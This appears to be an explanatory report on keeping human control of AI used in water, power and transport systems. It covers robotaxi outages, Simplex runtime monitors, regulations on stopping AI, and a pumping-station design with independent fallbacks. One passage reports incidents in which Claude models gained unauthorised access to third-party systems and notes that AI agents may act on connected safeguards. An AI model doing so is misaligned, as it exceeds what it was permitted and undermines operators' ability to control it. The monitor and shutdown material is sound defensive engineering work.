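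In the replica, the agent did nearly as well as one that could see everything the intruder did. But the agent updates its guesses with a model of how the attacker behaves, and a real attacker may behave differently (Pogorelec, 2026, *Turn it off and on again, but for critical infrastructure*). Le and Stadler estimated that a full model of the traffic would need about 100 million measurements, which would take 95 years to collect at one every 30 seconds. They collected 40,000 in 14 days and used a simpler model. They did not test other plants or other types of attack, and they left operational safety for later work.

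False alarms could be a serious problem even with a good agent. It makes about a million decisions a year. If it wrongly reset a process once in 100,000 decisions (an invented rate), the plant would have about ten needless interruptions a year. If a real intrusion happened once in ten years, there would be about a hundred false alarms for each intrusion.

A reset can also cut off the operators, because their screens lose contact with a PLC until they receive its new address. A false alarm during a real emergency could therefore leave them unable to monitor the PLC from their screens, though a gauge and a handwheel at the tank would still work. Pogorelec suggests a more modest use of the same idea, in which a screen shows the probability that an intruder has broken into each computer and the operator decides whether to reset anything.

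### How learned behaviour differs from a program

An engineer can check a PLC's program by reading it and comparing it with a page of requirements. A large AI model is harder to check because its behaviour depends on millions or billions of learned numbers, and usually nobody can write a short specification to compare them with. For example, engineers might use AI to detect the vibrations that mean a pump is about to fail partly because they can't state exactly which vibrations those are.

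Engineers therefore have to test the model on examples, and even ten thousand examples may not include a situation in which it fails. Leveson's warning about flawed requirements also applies to training data, because a situation missing from the data can do the same harm as one missing from a specification.

A model can also drift, which means it becomes less accurate because conditions have changed since it was trained. Suppose a model has learned a town's water demand and then a brewery opens. Its forecasts are now wrong every weekday morning, although no part has broken and no alarm sounds.

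Retraining the model can correct drift, but the old test results then no longer apply to the model in use. If a supplier updates its model every month and a plant needs six weeks to test a version, the supplier will replace each version before the plant finishes testing it. An owner can refuse updates as long as the supplier keeps the old version running.

Many large models run in remote data centres, so the plant also needs a working connection and data centre, and a supplier that is still in business. American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026) warns that data centre disruptions could cause failures across other critical systems. Lee expects a downturn in the AI market at some point and asks what a plant would do if its AI became unavailable overnight. He advises companies to list everything that depends on AI and to keep the ability to operate without it. A model that runs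 on the plant's own computers would keep working if the connection failed, but it would still share the site's power supply.

### One model in several jobs

A company that buys a capable model for one job has good reasons to use it for others, since it has already paid for the connection and trained the staff. Suppose a waterworks uses one model for four jobs, and the model attributes a particular sudden fall in pressure to a broken sensor when a main has actually burst.

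| Job | What the model does |
|---|---|
| Runs the process | Ignores the reading and keeps pumping |
| Interprets the alarms | Moves the low-pressure alarm to the bottom of the list |
| Advises the operator | Recommends replacing the sensor |
| Writes maintenance code | Has already written a filter that discards such readings |

The operator sees the pumps running normally, a quiet alarm list and a clear explanation. All three come from the same mistake by the AI, so they seem to confirm each other. In the beta-factor model, β would be 1 for this fault, however rarely the AI failed in general. An ordinary pressure alarm that bypassed the AI would give her a reason to doubt the explanation.

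Using a different model for each job should help, but how much is uncertain. One supplier may train several models on much the same data, and models from different suppliers may run in the same data centre. As with Knight and Leveson's programs, an owner would have to test whether two models fail on the same cases before treating them as independent.

The same dependency can extend across industries. One attack on the systems behind AI could affect many of them, according to SC Media's *Report calls for AI sector to be designated critical infrastructure* (2026). Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, wants the US government to make that designation, partly because it argues that no rules or policies adequately manage risks across the whole sector (ARI, 2026). Designation would bring federal help to protect the systems behind AI, but a waterworks would still need its own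 way to run without them.

An AI agent with network access may also act on connected safeguards itself. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) makes this more credible, as it describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real third-party systems.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and darkened many of its traffic lights. Waymo had programmed its driverless taxis there to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. But a car would sometimes send remote staff a request to confirm that it was safe to go, and wait for the answer.

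Waymo (2026) described the day in a filing to California's utilities regulator. The mayor's message in this timeline comes from Mass Transit (2026).

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| About 12:00 | The first signals go dark, and the cars cope |
| About 15:00 | Waymo starts recalling cars because some of its own sites have lost power |
| About 17:00 | Requests for confirmation rise far above normal |
| 17:46 | The mayor texts Waymo's chief executive that a car is blocking a fire engine |
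| About 17:55 | Waymo suspends the service |

The cars handled most of the dark signals. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), they crossed more than 7,000 that day. But the 829 cars that drove in the affected area made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. The cars drove on by themselves after more than 96% of these stops, and people had to retrieve them after the rest. Some of the stops had causes other than the dark signals, such as ordinary congestion.

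The city's transportation authority, SFCTA, counted at least 63 manual retrievals, which fits Waymo's percentage. It also reported over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but it seems to have confused stops with cars. At least three cars got in the way of emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the power cut.

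Remote help failed because too many requests came at once. In an invented example, 800 cars normally make 400 requests an hour, and the remote staff can answer 1,200, three times the normal load. If a power cut raises the number of requests to 1,500 an hour, the queue grows by 300 an hour. After 20 minutes, 100 cars are waiting, and a new request takes about five minutes to reach a person. Outsiders cannot do this calculation with real numbers because Waymo declined to tell the city how many remote staff it had per car. A utility faces the same problem when 120 substations need a crew at once.

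Emergency crews could also get help through a telephone hotline. City dispatchers called it 31 times and once waited 53 minutes, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. Waymo told the city that the surge in requests from cars had also delayed answers on the hotline. Both channels therefore failed at the same time, when the city needed the hotline to get cars moved.

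Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety quoted by Fortune (2025), called it an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. This is mostly fair because Waymo could have suspended the service earlier. But the design also relied on stopping as a safe response, and although one stopped taxi is usually just a nuisance, dozens can close streets that ambulances need. Stanford CIS notes that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might have had to free them in a particular order. That is difficult if the system treats each car separately.

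Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in requests, and can now mark a region as blacked out so that its cars ask for confirmation less often. This should shorten the queue, but it also removes some human checks and works only if the cars receive the message. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the power cut knocked out mobile networks as well as traffic signals.

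### More than a hundred stopped cars in Wuhan

A second fleet stopped on 31 March 2026, this time without a city-wide power cut. More than 100 robotaxis halted in Wuhan, China, because of a "system malfunction", police told AP. The cars belonged to the technology company Baidu's Apollo Go service. Gioino (2026) reports that some passengers were stuck for up to two hours.

*Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) includes an interview with a passenger whose car stopped on an elevated ring road. Customer service did not answer. The doors opened, but he stayed inside because traffic was passing close by. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, thought the most likely cause was a broken connection between the cars and Baidu's central computers. Baidu had not explained the failure when the article appeared. If Zhu is right, the fault that stopped the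 cars also made it harder for remote staff to help them.

### The Carnegie paper

*Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, December 2026), a paper from the think tank Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, argues that operators of critical infrastructure are adopting AI faster than anyone is making it safe to depend on. Kolasky used to direct the National Risk Management Center at CISA, according to CyberScoop.

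Their argument starts from a mutual dependence. AI is becoming essential to managing electricity, transport and communications, and it needs electricity, water and communications to run. Suppose a grid company uses a remote model to plan how to restore power after a blackout. If the data centre's generators run out of fuel before the plan is finished, the company needs power to get its plan for restoring power.

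The paper also predicts that AI will replace workers gradually, which would leave fewer chances for people to intervene or return to the old way of working. The skill studies suggest this could happen even where workers stay, if they stop practising.

Pendleton and colleagues draw on a year of research and on experience with earlier technologies. Utilities began connecting their systems to the internet in the 1990s and have struggled with cyberattacks ever since. Large outages at cloud companies have also shown the risk of depending on a few suppliers. The comparison with the internet is persuasive about how long security problems can last, since attackers in Poland were still getting in through default passwords in 2025. It is a weaker guide to how often AI will fail, because a network connection mainly lets intruders in, while a model can also make mistakes without an intruder.

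They recommend that federal and state governments and companies use established resilience practices for AI in infrastructure. They want this done now, before reversing course becomes too expensive, and think the current AI boom is strong enough to bear the cost. That is probably true of the companies receiving hundreds of billions of dollars in investment, but less clear for a small waterworks, which would have to pay for its own gauges and crews.

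### The case for more AI

AI could also make infrastructure easier to defend and repair. The OT Cyber Coalition, an industry group, argues in *The Missing Pillar of AI Security* that attackers already use AI to target industrial controllers faster than traditional defences can respond. It recommends AI-based defences along with measures to keep services running. The report draws on four roundtables with nearly 70 participants, so it offers informed opinion rather than measurements of how well such defences work.

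Speed is the best argument for this view. Repair crews could not have kept pace with the attack on Poland's wind and solar farms, but an automatic defence could act at every site at once.

Better detection can also shorten an outage. Lee reports that industrial companies with comprehensive monitoring detected and contained ransomware in an average of five days, compared with 42 days across the industry. The comparison is about monitoring in general, not AI, and companies that pay for good monitoring may be better run in other ways. Dragos also sells such monitoring. Better detection doesn't always need AI, since a simple monitor would have detected that FirstEnergy's alarms had gone silent.

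AI could help manual crews too. In the earlier example, 15 crews needed 12 hours to visit 120 substations. If a model correctly identified the 40 that needed a visit, the crews would finish in four hours. But a manager might then cut the crews to five, since they could visit those 40 in the original 12 hours. If the attack also disabled the model, the five crews would have to visit all 120 substations, which would take 36 hours.

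## Designing an intervention path that does not depend on the AI

Operators who take control away from an AI need something else to run the process. Control engineers worked on this problem long before today's AI, because any complicated controller can contain mistakes that nobody has found. One of their solutions is to pair the complicated controller with a much simpler one that they can check thoroughly.

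### The Simplex architecture

Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, described this design, known as the Simplex architecture, in a 2001 article. In *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, Sha illustrates the idea with two list-sorting programs, a fast one that nobody can prove correct and a slow one that has been proven correct. The computer runs the fast program, checks that the result is in order, and uses the slow program if the check fails or time runs out.

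With a physical process, there is often no way to check whether a command is correct. But a monitor can check whether the simple controller could still rescue the process afterwards. Simplex does this in every control interval, which might be a fraction of a second for a robot or several minutes for a water tank:

1. Sensors measure the state of the process.
2. The complex controller, such as an AI, proposes a command.
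3. The monitor predicts the state that the command would lead to.
4. If the simple controller could recover from that state, the command goes through.
5. If not, a switch gives control to the simple controller, which brings the process back to a comfortable state. The monitor can then let the complex controller resume.

Let x be the current state, u the proposed command, and F(x, u) the predicted state at the end of the interval. Let R be the recoverable region, meaning all the states from which the simple controller can keep the process safe from then on. The rule is:

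carry out u if F(x, u) is in R; otherwise switch to the simple controller

In words, the AI may do anything that leaves the simple controller able to recover.

R is smaller than the set of currently safe states. Crenshaw's (2008) dissertation, *Architecture Reference Models for Early Safety Analysis*, gives the example of a car three metres from a wall and moving towards it at three metres per second. The car is safe now but will hit the wall in a second. A monitor that waited for the car to become unsafe would switch to the simple controller too late. Under the Simplex rule, the process starts in R and every accepted command keeps it there, so the simple controller can still recover whenever the monitor rejects a command.

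Sha's real-world example is the Boeing 777, which has sophisticated normal flight-control software and a secondary controller based on the older, simpler control laws of the 747. The normal software should keep the aircraft within the range of conditions that the secondary controller can handle.

N-version programming also uses several programs, but each has to do the whole difficult job, whereas the backup in Simplex has an easier one. According to *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, Foo's slides about Sha's article, Sha argues that reliability depends less on the degree of diversity than on having a simple, reliable core. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) applies this to controllers built on large AI models, and stresses that the safe controller need not offer the same functions as the AI controller. At a waterworks, for example, the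 AI could save electricity while the backup only kept the water flowing.

### Tests with learned controllers

Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction*, used Simplex on a delivery robot that had to stay within one metre of its path. The AI had learned to steer by imitating examples, and its backups were two versions of a conventional path-following controller.

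The researchers calculated R before the robot drove. They grouped the possible paths by how sharply they curved, then worked out for each group which positions and headings the backup could recover from. While driving, the monitor checks only the curves just ahead. This makes R larger than if the backup had to handle every possible curve, so the AI can stay in control for longer.

The robot stayed within its limit when the researchers deliberately introduced faults, and the monitor also protected it from the AI's mistakes. Each check took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 at worst, less than a tenth of the control interval, so the monitor is fast enough, at least for this robot. But the state in this experiment was only two numbers, the robot's distance from the path and its angle to it. A power grid has thousands, and calculating R becomes much harder as the number grows.

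*The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025) tested the design on a balancing pendulum and a small rover. In both cases, the backup prevented failures caused by the AI. For the rover, the paper defined R by simple limits, such as a maximum speed and a minimum distance from obstacles, instead of calculating it from equations. Larger plants may have to use simple limits too.

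Nesti and colleagues ran the AI and the backup on one chip, with software that keeps the two apart. This protects the backup if the AI crashes or an intruder takes over the AI's half of the chip, but not if the chip burns out. They chose one chip because small robots have little room or power. A pumping station has room for two computers, so its owner has less reason to put both on one chip.

### What the monitor can miss

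A monitor with a faulty sensor may fail to detect that the process is leaving R. Crenshaw notes that Simplex could not have kept an early test pendulum upright if its sensor had failed. Where sensing relies on AI, for example to recognise obstacles in camera images, *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) recommends using different algorithms or different kinds of sensor instead of copies of the same one.

The monitor also protects only what it measures. One that tracks the level in a water tank will not notice too much chlorine.

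Both the prediction and R come from a model of the process, which may stop being accurate. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha warn in *RSimplex* that physical damage can change how a machine responds, so that the original backup no longer works. The proof that the simple controller can recover then no longer applies, because it assumes an undamaged machine.

The hardest cases are services that cannot be stopped safely. The simple controller could just brake a delivery robot, but it has to keep a water supply or a power grid running, perhaps for weeks. Engineers also have to prove that it can, and a backup that meets these requirements may no longer be simple.

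Simplex also doesn't provide a manual path, because the monitor, the switch and the backup are all automatic. If the monitor can block an operator's commands as well as the AI's, the operator has no independent control. Sha treats people as another component that nobody can verify, such as a patient who controls a painkiller pump and might press the button too often. Limiting the patient makes sense, but a plant operator also needs a control that still works when the monitor is wrong.

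### The joint guidance on AI in operational technology

In December 2025, the Australian Cyber Security Centre, CISA and agencies from five other countries published joint guidance on using AI in OT. It covers much more than fallbacks, including staff training, supplier contracts and data protection. Its main advice on keeping control is in the left-hand column below.

| The agencies' advice | What they leave to the owner |
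|---|---|
| Have a way to return any AI-run process to conventional automation or manual control | Which of the two, how quickly, and which failures it must survive |
| Set thresholds for leaving AI mode, for example when the AI's output falls below performance or safety limits | The numbers, and who or what measures them |
| Limit the AI's active control of equipment when no person is in the loop | How much control is too much, and how long the person has to react |
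| Push data out of the OT network to the AI, without giving the AI persistent access back in | How an AI that runs equipment would then send its commands |
| Plan how to bypass or replace the AI when it fails | How often to practise this |

The agencies are firmest about language models, which they say "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT because these models can invent plausible but false information. They do not rule out all other AI, and note that some modern PLCs already run small trained models to help keep a process in a known safe state.

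They also warn that staff who rely on AI may lose the skill to work without it, and advise training them to check its output against other evidence, such as voltage readings, vibration or their own senses. Owners should ask suppliers whether a product can work without a constant internet connection, and keep the right to turn off its AI features.

Pushing data outwards may be the most useful item on the list, because it removes a route that an intruder could use. It works well for an AI that only advises, since a person enters the new set point and the AI needs no inbound connection. An AI that adjusts pumps every few minutes does need one, and the agencies do not explain how to allow it without reopening a route for intruders. Both of their worked examples concern AI that predicts when equipment will need maintenance, so the guidance is least detailed for AI that has the most control.

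Some vagueness is reasonable in guidance that covers both dams and factories, since no single threshold would suit them all. But the agencies could have said that the fallback must not share a network, computer or sensor with the AI, which would make sense almost anywhere. The guidance is voluntary, and a company could follow it to the letter with a "manual mode" button on the AI's own screen.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

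The European Union's AI Act is binding, but its rules on human control do not apply yet. Article 14 covers AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk. According to *Article 14*, the European Commission's online copy of the current text, people must be able to disregard, override or reverse such a system's output. They must also be able to halt the system in a safe state with a "stop" button or something similar.

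The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect in July, postponed these rules. The National Law Review reports that the date for AI in critical infrastructure moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in products such as medical devices, the date is now 2 August 2028. For industrial machinery, the Commission must instead add matching requirements to the machinery rules by that same date.

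Article 14 may still not apply to many systems. In water and energy supply, the Act treats AI as high-risk if it is a safety component. The amended text excludes AI used solely for purposes such as convenience or improving performance, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. An AI that schedules pumps to save electricity is presumably a safety component if the town would run out of water when it failed. But if a good fallback would keep the water flowing, the supplier could argue that the AI is not a safety component.

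A system already in use before the rules apply is also exempt until its design changes significantly. However, suppliers and users of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

Article 14 does not require the stop button to be independent of the AI. It allows the supplier to build the oversight measures into the AI system itself, so the button could work by sending a message to the software it is supposed to stop. It also does not require the service to continue after the button is pressed, even though a waterworks may not be able to halt safely.

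### Montana's Right to Compute Act

Montana came close to adopting a stronger rule. The Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025), as introduced in January 2025, would have required any company that uses AI to control critical infrastructure to be able to disable the AI and return to human control "within a reasonable amount of time". The company would also have had to test a plan for running the facility without the AI, and review that plan every year.

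The governor signed the act on 16 April 2025 without either requirement. The title of the bill that the Montana Legislature passed replaces "shutdown capabilities" with "a risk management policy". Montana Free Press' *2025 Capitol Tracker* (2025) still describes the bill as requiring shutdowns, which is out of date.

The law now in force, Montana Code Annotated's *Infrastructure controlled by critical artificial intelligence system* (2025), requires the company to write a reasonable risk management policy that considers a recognised framework, such as NIST's. The company may write the policy after the AI is running, and a plan prepared under federal requirements satisfies the duty. The duty applies only to AI that plays a substantial part in a "consequential decision", a term the act doesn't define. A company that takes NIST's framework seriously may well plan for a shutdown, but the law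 doesn't require it to.

| Text | Binding? | Must people be able to stop the AI? | Must the service continue without it? | Must the fallback be independent of the AI? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint guidance, 2025 | No | Advised | Advised, by conventional or manual control | Not specified |
| EU Article 14 | From December 2027 for infrastructure | Yes | No | No |
| Montana, as introduced | Never became law | Yes | Yes, with a tested plan | Only in that it must work without the AI |
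| Montana, as enacted | Yes | No | No | No |

An owner who complied with every binding rule in this table could still have no independent fallback.

### A pumping station with an AI optimizer

Suppose a station pumps drinking water to a hilltop tank that supplies a town. The tank holds 2,000 cubic metres, and the bottom 300 are reserved for fighting fires. The town uses up to 150 cubic metres an hour, and the pumps can deliver 250. An AI in a remote data centre schedules the pumps to run when electricity is cheap.

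The owner believes there are two fallbacks. A conventional program can start the pumps when the tank is low and stop them when it is full, and an operator can run them by hand. In this table, bold marks each part that more than one path needs.

| | AI | Conventional control | Manual control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensing | **Level transmitter in the tank** | **Level transmitter in the tank** | **Level transmitter in the tank**, shown on a screen |
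| Decision | Model in the data centre | Fixed rule in the **station's PLC** | **Operator on call** |
| Command | Schedule sent to the **PLC** | Output of the **PLC** | Touch screen connected to the **PLC** |
| Power | **Mains** | **Mains** | **Mains** |
| Communications | Internet and **radio link to the tank** | **Radio link to the tank** | **Radio link to the tank** |
| People | **Operator on call**, who supervises | **Operator on call**, who answers alarms | **Operator on call**, who drives to the station |

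A fault in the PLC, the transmitter, the radio link or the mains disables all three paths. The fallbacks cover only failures of the AI and its internet connection.

The owner can remove the shared parts one at a time:

1. An electrician wires a switch marked "hand", "off" and "auto" into the pump's motor starter. In the "hand" position, the pump runs whatever the PLC does.

2. A mechanic fits a mechanical pressure gauge to the pipe that leads up to the tank. With the pumps off, each metre of water above the gauge adds about 0.1 bar, so the dial shows how full the tank is. The operator no longer needs the transmitter, the radio link or the screen.

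3. An engineer moves the fixed rule to a second, much simpler controller with its own pressure sensor and battery. This controller sits between the PLC and the hand switch and also serves as the Simplex monitor. Nobody can reprogram it over the network, so neither can an AI agent that has got into the station's other systems.

4. The owner installs a diesel generator that the operator can start without the mains or the PLC.

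5. The owner trains three more people to run the station, so that it does not depend on one person being healthy and nearby.

All three paths still use the same pumps and the same pipe. A second pump would provide a backup if a bearing wore out, and a connection for a mobile pump would provide one if the building caught fire. None of these would work if the pipe burst, so the owner would need to be able to repair it before the tank ran out.

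### Setting the threshold for leaving AI mode

The joint guidance recommends a threshold without giving a number. The Simplex rule can supply one for this station. The AI may carry out a command only if:

predicted volume − peak demand × time to start the fallback ≥ fire reserve

| Fallback the owner wants to rely on | Time until the pumps start | Lowest volume the AI may leave |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional controller | 1 minute | 303 cubic metres |
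| Operator on call | 2 hours | 600 cubic metres |
| Operator on call, in heavy snow | 4 hours | 900 cubic metres |

If the owner relies only on the conventional controller, the AI can draw the tank down almost to the reserve. If that controller then failed, the town would be using its firefighting water within a minute or so, long before an operator could arrive. The owner therefore chooses 600 cubic metres.

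Suppose the tank holds 630 cubic metres and the AI's next command is to leave the pumps off for 15 minutes. At peak demand the town would use 37.5 cubic metres in that time, leaving 592.5. That is below 600, so the monitor blocks the command and the conventional controller starts the pumps. If the controller fails to start them, 330 cubic metres remain above the reserve, enough to supply the town during the operator's two-hour journey.

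With this margin, the AI can no longer use about 300 of the 1,700 cubic metres above the reserve to save electricity. The calculation also holds only if its assumptions are correct. For example, if a main bursts in the town and leaks 400 cubic metres an hour, a tank at the threshold reaches the reserve in 45 minutes. The pumps cannot keep up with such a leak, so somebody would have to close a valve in the town.

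### Cancelling queued commands

Disconnecting the AI doesn't cancel commands it has already sent. Suppose that at midnight it sends the PLC a schedule that turns the pumps off from 17:00 to 21:00, when electricity is expensive. At 16:00 the operator notices strange behaviour and unplugs the AI's network cable. The PLC still turns the pumps off at 17:00, because it already has the schedule.

The title of a November 2026 guest column in Water Online states this requirement: *A Water Utility's AI Stop Command Must Reach Every Pending Task*. At the station, commands could be waiting in the PLC's schedule, in the device that relays messages from the internet, and in the data centre. If the AI is an agent that also orders chemicals or books maintenance, some of its tasks may be waiting on other companies' computers.

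The engineer can deal with the station's own queue in three ways:

- Each command expires after 15 minutes unless the AI renews it, so a disconnected AI soon has no valid commands left.
- Leaving AI mode erases the PLC's schedule.
- Each command carries a session number, and the number changes whenever somebody leaves AI mode. The PLC rejects any command with an old number, including one that arrives late because the network was slow.

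While the hand switch is in the "hand" position, queued commands have no effect. But when the operator turns the switch back to "auto", any command still in the queue could take effect, possibly days later. Some actions also shouldn't stop halfway. If a valve is half closed when the AI loses control, it may need to finish closing or open again, and the engineer has to decide which in advance.

### A test with the AI disconnected

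The owner should test the whole intervention path with the AI disconnected, since a "manual mode" may have a hidden dependence on it. If the utility also uses AI to sort alarms or advise staff, those systems have to be off too. The test should start on a low-demand day with the tank nearly full and somebody at the station who can end the test.

| Step | The station passes if |
|---|---|
| Unplug the AI's network cable while commands are waiting | The conventional controller takes over within a minute and no waiting command takes effect |
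| Turn off the PLC and the conventional controller, then call the operator on duty without warning | The pumps are running by hand within two hours |
| Run by hand for 24 hours, using only the pressure gauge to judge the level | The tank never falls below 600 cubic metres or overflows |
| Switch off the mains for part of that time | The operator starts the generator and the pumps resume |
| Return to AI mode | The PLC rejects every command from before the test |

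Unplugging the cable is a better test than pressing "stop" on the AI's screen, because the button might work only while the AI does. Calling the operator without warning also makes the test better, because somebody who knows about it will be waiting near the car with the right keys.

The owner should repeat the test every year with a different operator, and repeat at least the first and last steps whenever the supplier changes the AI. One day of manual work would reveal a missing key or a gauge that nobody can read, but it cannot show that the crew could manage the months of isolation that CI Fortify asks operators to plan for.

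The results also show whether the threshold is right. If the operator takes three hours to start the pumps instead of two, the minimum volume the AI must leave increases from 600 to 750 cubic metres. The AI should stay disconnected until the owner has changed the threshold in the monitor.
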